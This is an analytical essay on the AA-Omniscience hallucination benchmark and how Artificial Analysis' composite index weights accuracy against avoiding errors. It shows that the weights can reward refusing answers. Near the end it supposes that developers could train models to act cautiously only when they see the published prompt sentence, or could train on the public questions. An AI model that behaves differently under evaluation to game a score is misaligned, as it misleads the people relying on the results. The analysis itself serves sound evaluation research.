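The hallucination rate is twice the error rate here because it excludes the questions the model got right. Partially correct answers count as not correct, but not as errors.

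The test's headline measure is the net score, which Artificial Analysis at first called the Omniscience Index and which corresponds to an error penalty of L = 1. At launch, models ranked very differently on net score than on accuracy. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so its net score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered only 16% correctly but ranked above GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

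Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one. GPT-5 would then have scored about +14, well above a program that always refused, but the break-even probability would have fallen from 50% to 33%.

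### Accuracy now counts twice as much

The composite index uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) as separate components, rather than the net score. The table gives their weights, which come from VentureBeat for January and from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for the later versions.

| Index version | Introduced | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Total |
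|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 15% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the June version as a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. It gave no reason for making accuracy count twice as much as avoiding errors. In September the company raised both weights by a quarter. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it wanted 40% of the index to come from private material, double the previous share, to make the index harder for developers to game. AA-Omniscience is one of the three tests that make up this 40%, which explains why it gained weight overall, but not why its two components have different weights.

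### What the composite rewards

The calculations that follow apply the published weights and results, but they are not Artificial Analysis' own. AA-Omniscience adds this many points to a model's index, which has a maximum of 100:

(accuracy weight × accuracy) + (non-hallucination weight × (1 − hallucination rate)).

The table applies this to three Google models and to a program that refuses every question. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are from January 2026, and the other two models' figures are from March.

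| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points, weights 6.25 and 6.25 | Points, weights 8 and 4 | Points, weights 10 and 5 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 6.25 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | −31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 33 |

Under the January weights, a model that refused every question would have scored about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which at the time led on both accuracy and net score. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that got less than 1% of the questions right, also scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro. The June weights reversed both results.

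With equal weights, a model that refuses every question scores higher than any model whose hallucination rate is higher than its accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 4 March 2026, this applied to every model with detailed results except Gemini 3.1 Pro. When accuracy counts double, refusing every question scores higher only if the other model's hallucination rate is more than twice its accuracy. A model that refused everything would fail the rest of the index, so no developer would build one. But a developer could gain by making a model refuse more factual questions, including some that it could answer.

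Equal weights could also lower a model's score for giving a correct answer. In the example of 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 skipped, the model earns 6.25 × 0.50 + 6.25 × 0.50 = 6.25 points. Suppose it learns one more fact and correctly answers a question it used to skip, so that it has 51 right, 25 wrong and 24 skipped. Accuracy rises to 51%, but the 25 errors are now a share of 49 wrong or skipped questions instead of 50, so the hallucination rate rises to 51.02%. The total falls to 6.249 points. The loss is tiny, but a correct answer should not lower the score. The net score would rise from 25 to 26.

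The same fault affected a real model more noticeably. Between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, two OpenAI models for programming, accuracy rose from 41% to 52% and the error rate fell from 43% to 42%, yet the points from AA-Omniscience fell from 4.24 to 4.06. The newer model abstained less often, so errors made up a larger share of its responses that were not correct. Under the June weights, the points would have risen from 4.3 to 4.7.

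The composite's break-even probability depends on how well the model is already doing. Let A be its accuracy, H its hallucination rate and r the accuracy weight divided by the non-hallucination weight. Over a large number of questions, replacing one abstention with a correct answer raises accuracy by one question's share, which is worth r, and lowers the non-hallucination rate by H / (1 − A) of that share. Replacing it with a wrong answer lowers the non-hallucination rate by 1 / (1 − A). If p is the chance of being right, answering pays on average when

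pr − pH / (1 − A) − (1 − p) / (1 − A) > 0,

which rearranges to

p > 1 / [(1 − H) + r(1 − A)].

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Break-even, equal weights | Break-even, accuracy double | Break-even, net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 63% | 41% | 50% |
| The example above | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | Never pays | 71% | 50% |
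| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | Never pays | 96% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | Never pays | Never pays | 50% |

"Never pays" means that the model would lose points by answering even if it were certain to be right. To score well on the composite, accurate models therefore need to be more cautious than weak ones, and models that already guess a lot need to be more cautious than those that guess less. Doubling the relative weight of accuracy reduced this fault but did not remove it. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy in November 2026, is accurate enough that the fault still affects it. If it had answered one more question in every hundred correctly instead of abstaining, its points would have fallen from 8.36 to 8.35.

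An index could avoid this by using the net score, since each correct answer adds the same amount and each error subtracts the same amount. If the index rescaled net scores to a 0 to 100 scale, a program that refused everything would score 50. It would still rank below any model with more right answers than wrong ones.

Caution can also lower a model's score elsewhere in the index. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the current version and gives no points for "I don't know". Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 AA-Omniscience questions right and 30 wrong, and skips 10. If it stops giving ten doubtful answers, two of which were right, the test's contribution to its index score rises from 7.25 to 8.18 points. The same change on HLE-Diamond would lower the index score by 0.2 points, leaving a net gain. But if the extra caution lowered the model's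 average score on all the other tests by 1.1 points, it would cancel the 0.93-point gain from AA-Omniscience. The index therefore rewards a developer for making a model more cautious about facts, provided that the caution does not spread to programming and other work.

### Models released early in 2026

Seven pairs of successive models give an early view of what developers did. The newer model in each pair came out in January or February 2026, after the index began counting errors. The figures come from the 4 March leaderboard or are calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rates.

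| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29% → 27% | 64% → 25% | 90% → 34% | −35 → 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 40% → 22% | 91% → 50% | 16 → 33 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking → Kimi K2.5 | 30% → 34% | 50% → 42% | 72% → 65% | −20 → −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 32% → 40% | 32% → 28% | 47% → 46% | 0 → 12 |
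| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 46% → 46% | 32% → 33% | 60% → 61% | 13 → 14 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex → GPT-5.3 Codex | 41% → 52% | 43% → 42% | 73% → 87% | −2 → 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 → MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% → 26% | 53% → 66% | 67% → 89% | −33 → −40 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, made far fewer errors than their predecessors while answering almost as many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Gemini's 17-point gain in net score to fewer wrong guesses. Supporters of an error penalty hope for this response, but not every new model showed it. The hallucination rate hardly changed in Anthropic's two models and rose by 14 points or more in OpenAI's and MiniMax's. Six of the seven net scores improved, often because the newer model answered more questions correctly.

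The two large reductions substantially raised the models' composite scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about 2.5 points more from AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, it led the index by four points, so the reduction in guessing accounted for more than half of its lead. GLM-5's lower hallucination rate added 3.5 points to its score.

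Small differences between dates mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88% in January and 91% in March, although it was the same model. The company changed the model that marks the answers at some point between January and June, which may explain the difference. The Decoder puts the improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro at 38 points, while the March figures give 41. (The March summary also lists Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, but the model is absent from the detailed results and had scored 48% in November, so the zero is probably missing data.)

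A model's hallucination rate also depends on how much it reasons before answering. GPT-5.2's rate was 61% at medium effort and 80% at its highest setting, while its accuracy rose from 38% to 44%. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern, with a rate of 42% at medium effort and 54% at high effort. A developer can therefore change its result without retraining the model by choosing which setting to promote. Comparisons between models at different settings are also only rough.

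### Knowing more or guessing less

A developer can raise a model's net score by teaching it more facts or by making it guess less. The models near the top of the leaderboard after March 2026 reached their scores in different ways. The table combines several editions of the leaderboard. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximations derived from the other figures.

| Date | Questions | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
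|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Version 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31%* | 48% | 5 |
| March 2026 | Version 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22%* | 50% | 33 |
| April 2026 | Version 1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37%* | 86%* | 20 |
| August 2026 | Version 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22%* | 63%* | 43 |
| September 2026 | Version 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24%* | 73%* | 43 |
| November 2026 | Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 |
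| November 2026 | Version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 24 April, but it gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it did not get right. The index had by then been counting errors for more than three months, and GPT-5.5's developer, OpenAI, employed some of the researchers who proposed the error penalty. The guessing did little harm to the model's overall position. At medium effort, it matched Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the composite, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

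OpenAI could still have gained by reducing GPT-5.5's hallucination rate. Cutting it from 86% to 50% without losing accuracy would have added 2.25 points to the model's index score under the January weights and 1.4 under the June weights. In June GPT-5.5 scored 55, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model then available, so the improvement could have changed the order at the top, though the other tests offered larger gains. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 16 September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, so its hallucination rate was at most about 64%.

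Anthropic's leading models improved mainly through greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy on the original questions rose from 36% to 67% and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. The hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%, so the newer model gave fewer wrong answers overall but was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, which become fewer as accuracy rises. The remaining questions may also be ones on which a model's errors are harder for it to detect.

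xAI appears to have gone the other way. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in March. In April two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rates on the leaderboard, 17% and 22%. The more cautious version was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 32%, compared with 41% for Grok 4. That is a considerable loss, though part of it could come from differences in the models' size. Under the equal weights then in force, the version at 17% earned 5.2 points for not hallucinating, more than the 4.8 that Grok 4 earned from both components together.

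Google's newest models have gone furthest in reducing guesses. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, although its accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. AA-Omniscience contributed about 10.3 points to Carbon's composite score, compared with 8.4 to Fable 5.1's. Argon was not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly.

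Those figures come from a new set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with earlier ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, but the changes seem to have had little effect on hallucination rates. Command A+ had a rate of 14% on both the 18 August and the November *AA-Omniscience* leaderboards, and Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 73% in September to 69%. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is far larger.

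Artificial Analysis had also replaced the marking model again in August. It reported that most models' composite scores changed by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But non-hallucination made up only 4% of the composite at the time, so a half-point change in the composite could reflect a change of more than 12 points in the hallucination rate.

Very small models also do well on this measure. MiniCPM5-1B, which judging by its name has about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in August and September, at 1%. It gave almost no wrong answers, but it was far from the top on accuracy and net score. Someone who chose a model by hallucination rate alone could get one that rarely answers. Under the June weights, the 1% rate was worth about 4.0 points, while GPT-5.5's two components together were worth 5.1.

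### Whether the index caused the improvement

Artificial Analysis hoped to influence developers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, argued that not penalising wrong answers gives models and the labs that train them a reason to attempt every question. Artificial Analysis published 600 questions to help developers build more reliable models. According to Jackson and colleagues, these are enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy and hallucination rate. A developer could therefore use them to choose between versions before release, as developers did with private tests on Chatbot Arena.

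Gemini 3.1 Pro looks most like a response to the test. Google released it in February 2026, three months after the launch of AA-Omniscience, and its accuracy stayed almost the same while its guessing fell sharply. This suggests a change in when the model answers rather than in its knowledge. But the test's weight in the index may not have been the reason. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* had already drawn attention to Gemini 3 Pro's high hallucination rate in 2025, before the test was part of the index. Google could have been responding to bad publicity or customer complaints.

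No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a model to do better on AA-Omniscience. Google disclosed little about how it trained Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, the model's reinforcement learning covered multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and proving theorems. Abstention is not on that list, though Google may have trained for it without saying so.

Some of the improvement came before the test existed. Between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1, the hallucination rate at high effort fell from 82% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 41% to 38%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 the week before Artificial Analysis announced AA-Omniscience, so the leaderboard cannot explain this change. The change is similar enough to the improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro to show that a developer could make such a change for other reasons. The rate rose back to 80% in GPT-5.2 at its highest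 setting, after the leaderboard had started publishing hallucination rates.

The weight on non-hallucination fell from 6.25% to 4% in June and rose to 5% in September. If developers were closely tuning their models to the index, progress in reducing guesses should have slowed after June. Instead, the lowest guessing rates among leading models came in the autumn. However, Google may have started training the Gemini 4 models before June, and a few releases are not enough to detect the effect of changing a weight by about two percentage points. The January version also replaced three older tests and added two other new ones, so a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the error penalty even if developers had responded at once.

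A better study would test whether the caution extends to other questions. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for Gemini 3 Pro imply a hallucination rate of about 97%. Running the same test on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Gemini 4 models would show whether they guess less than Gemini 3 Pro did. If they abstained more only on AA-Omniscience, training for that benchmark would be a likely explanation. If they abstained more on both, a general change in training would be more plausible, though the index could still have prompted it.

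The wording of the prompt is a particular concern because Jackson and colleagues published it in full, including the sentence about preferring abstention to a wrong answer. A developer could train a model to be cautious when it sees such a sentence and to guess otherwise, even if the questions stayed private. Researchers could check for this by asking the same questions with and without the sentence. Moon's results give a reason to do so, since asking for a short reply was enough to undo the caution that his training had taught.

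Artificial Analysis has compared results on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The comparison was made at the launch of version 1.1, when developers had had little chance to train on the new public questions. It therefore shows that the public questions are representative, but not that developers don't train on them. Repeating the comparison with later models would be more informative, because better results on only the public questions would suggest that developers had trained on them.

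Anthropic reports a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models. Because Anthropic chose this measure itself, reporting it is more direct evidence of the company's priorities than a position on someone else's leaderboard. But publishing a score does not show that the company uses it to choose between versions of a model or as a reward in training. Under this measure, a developer can also reduce errors by adding knowledge, which is the main way Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience have improved.
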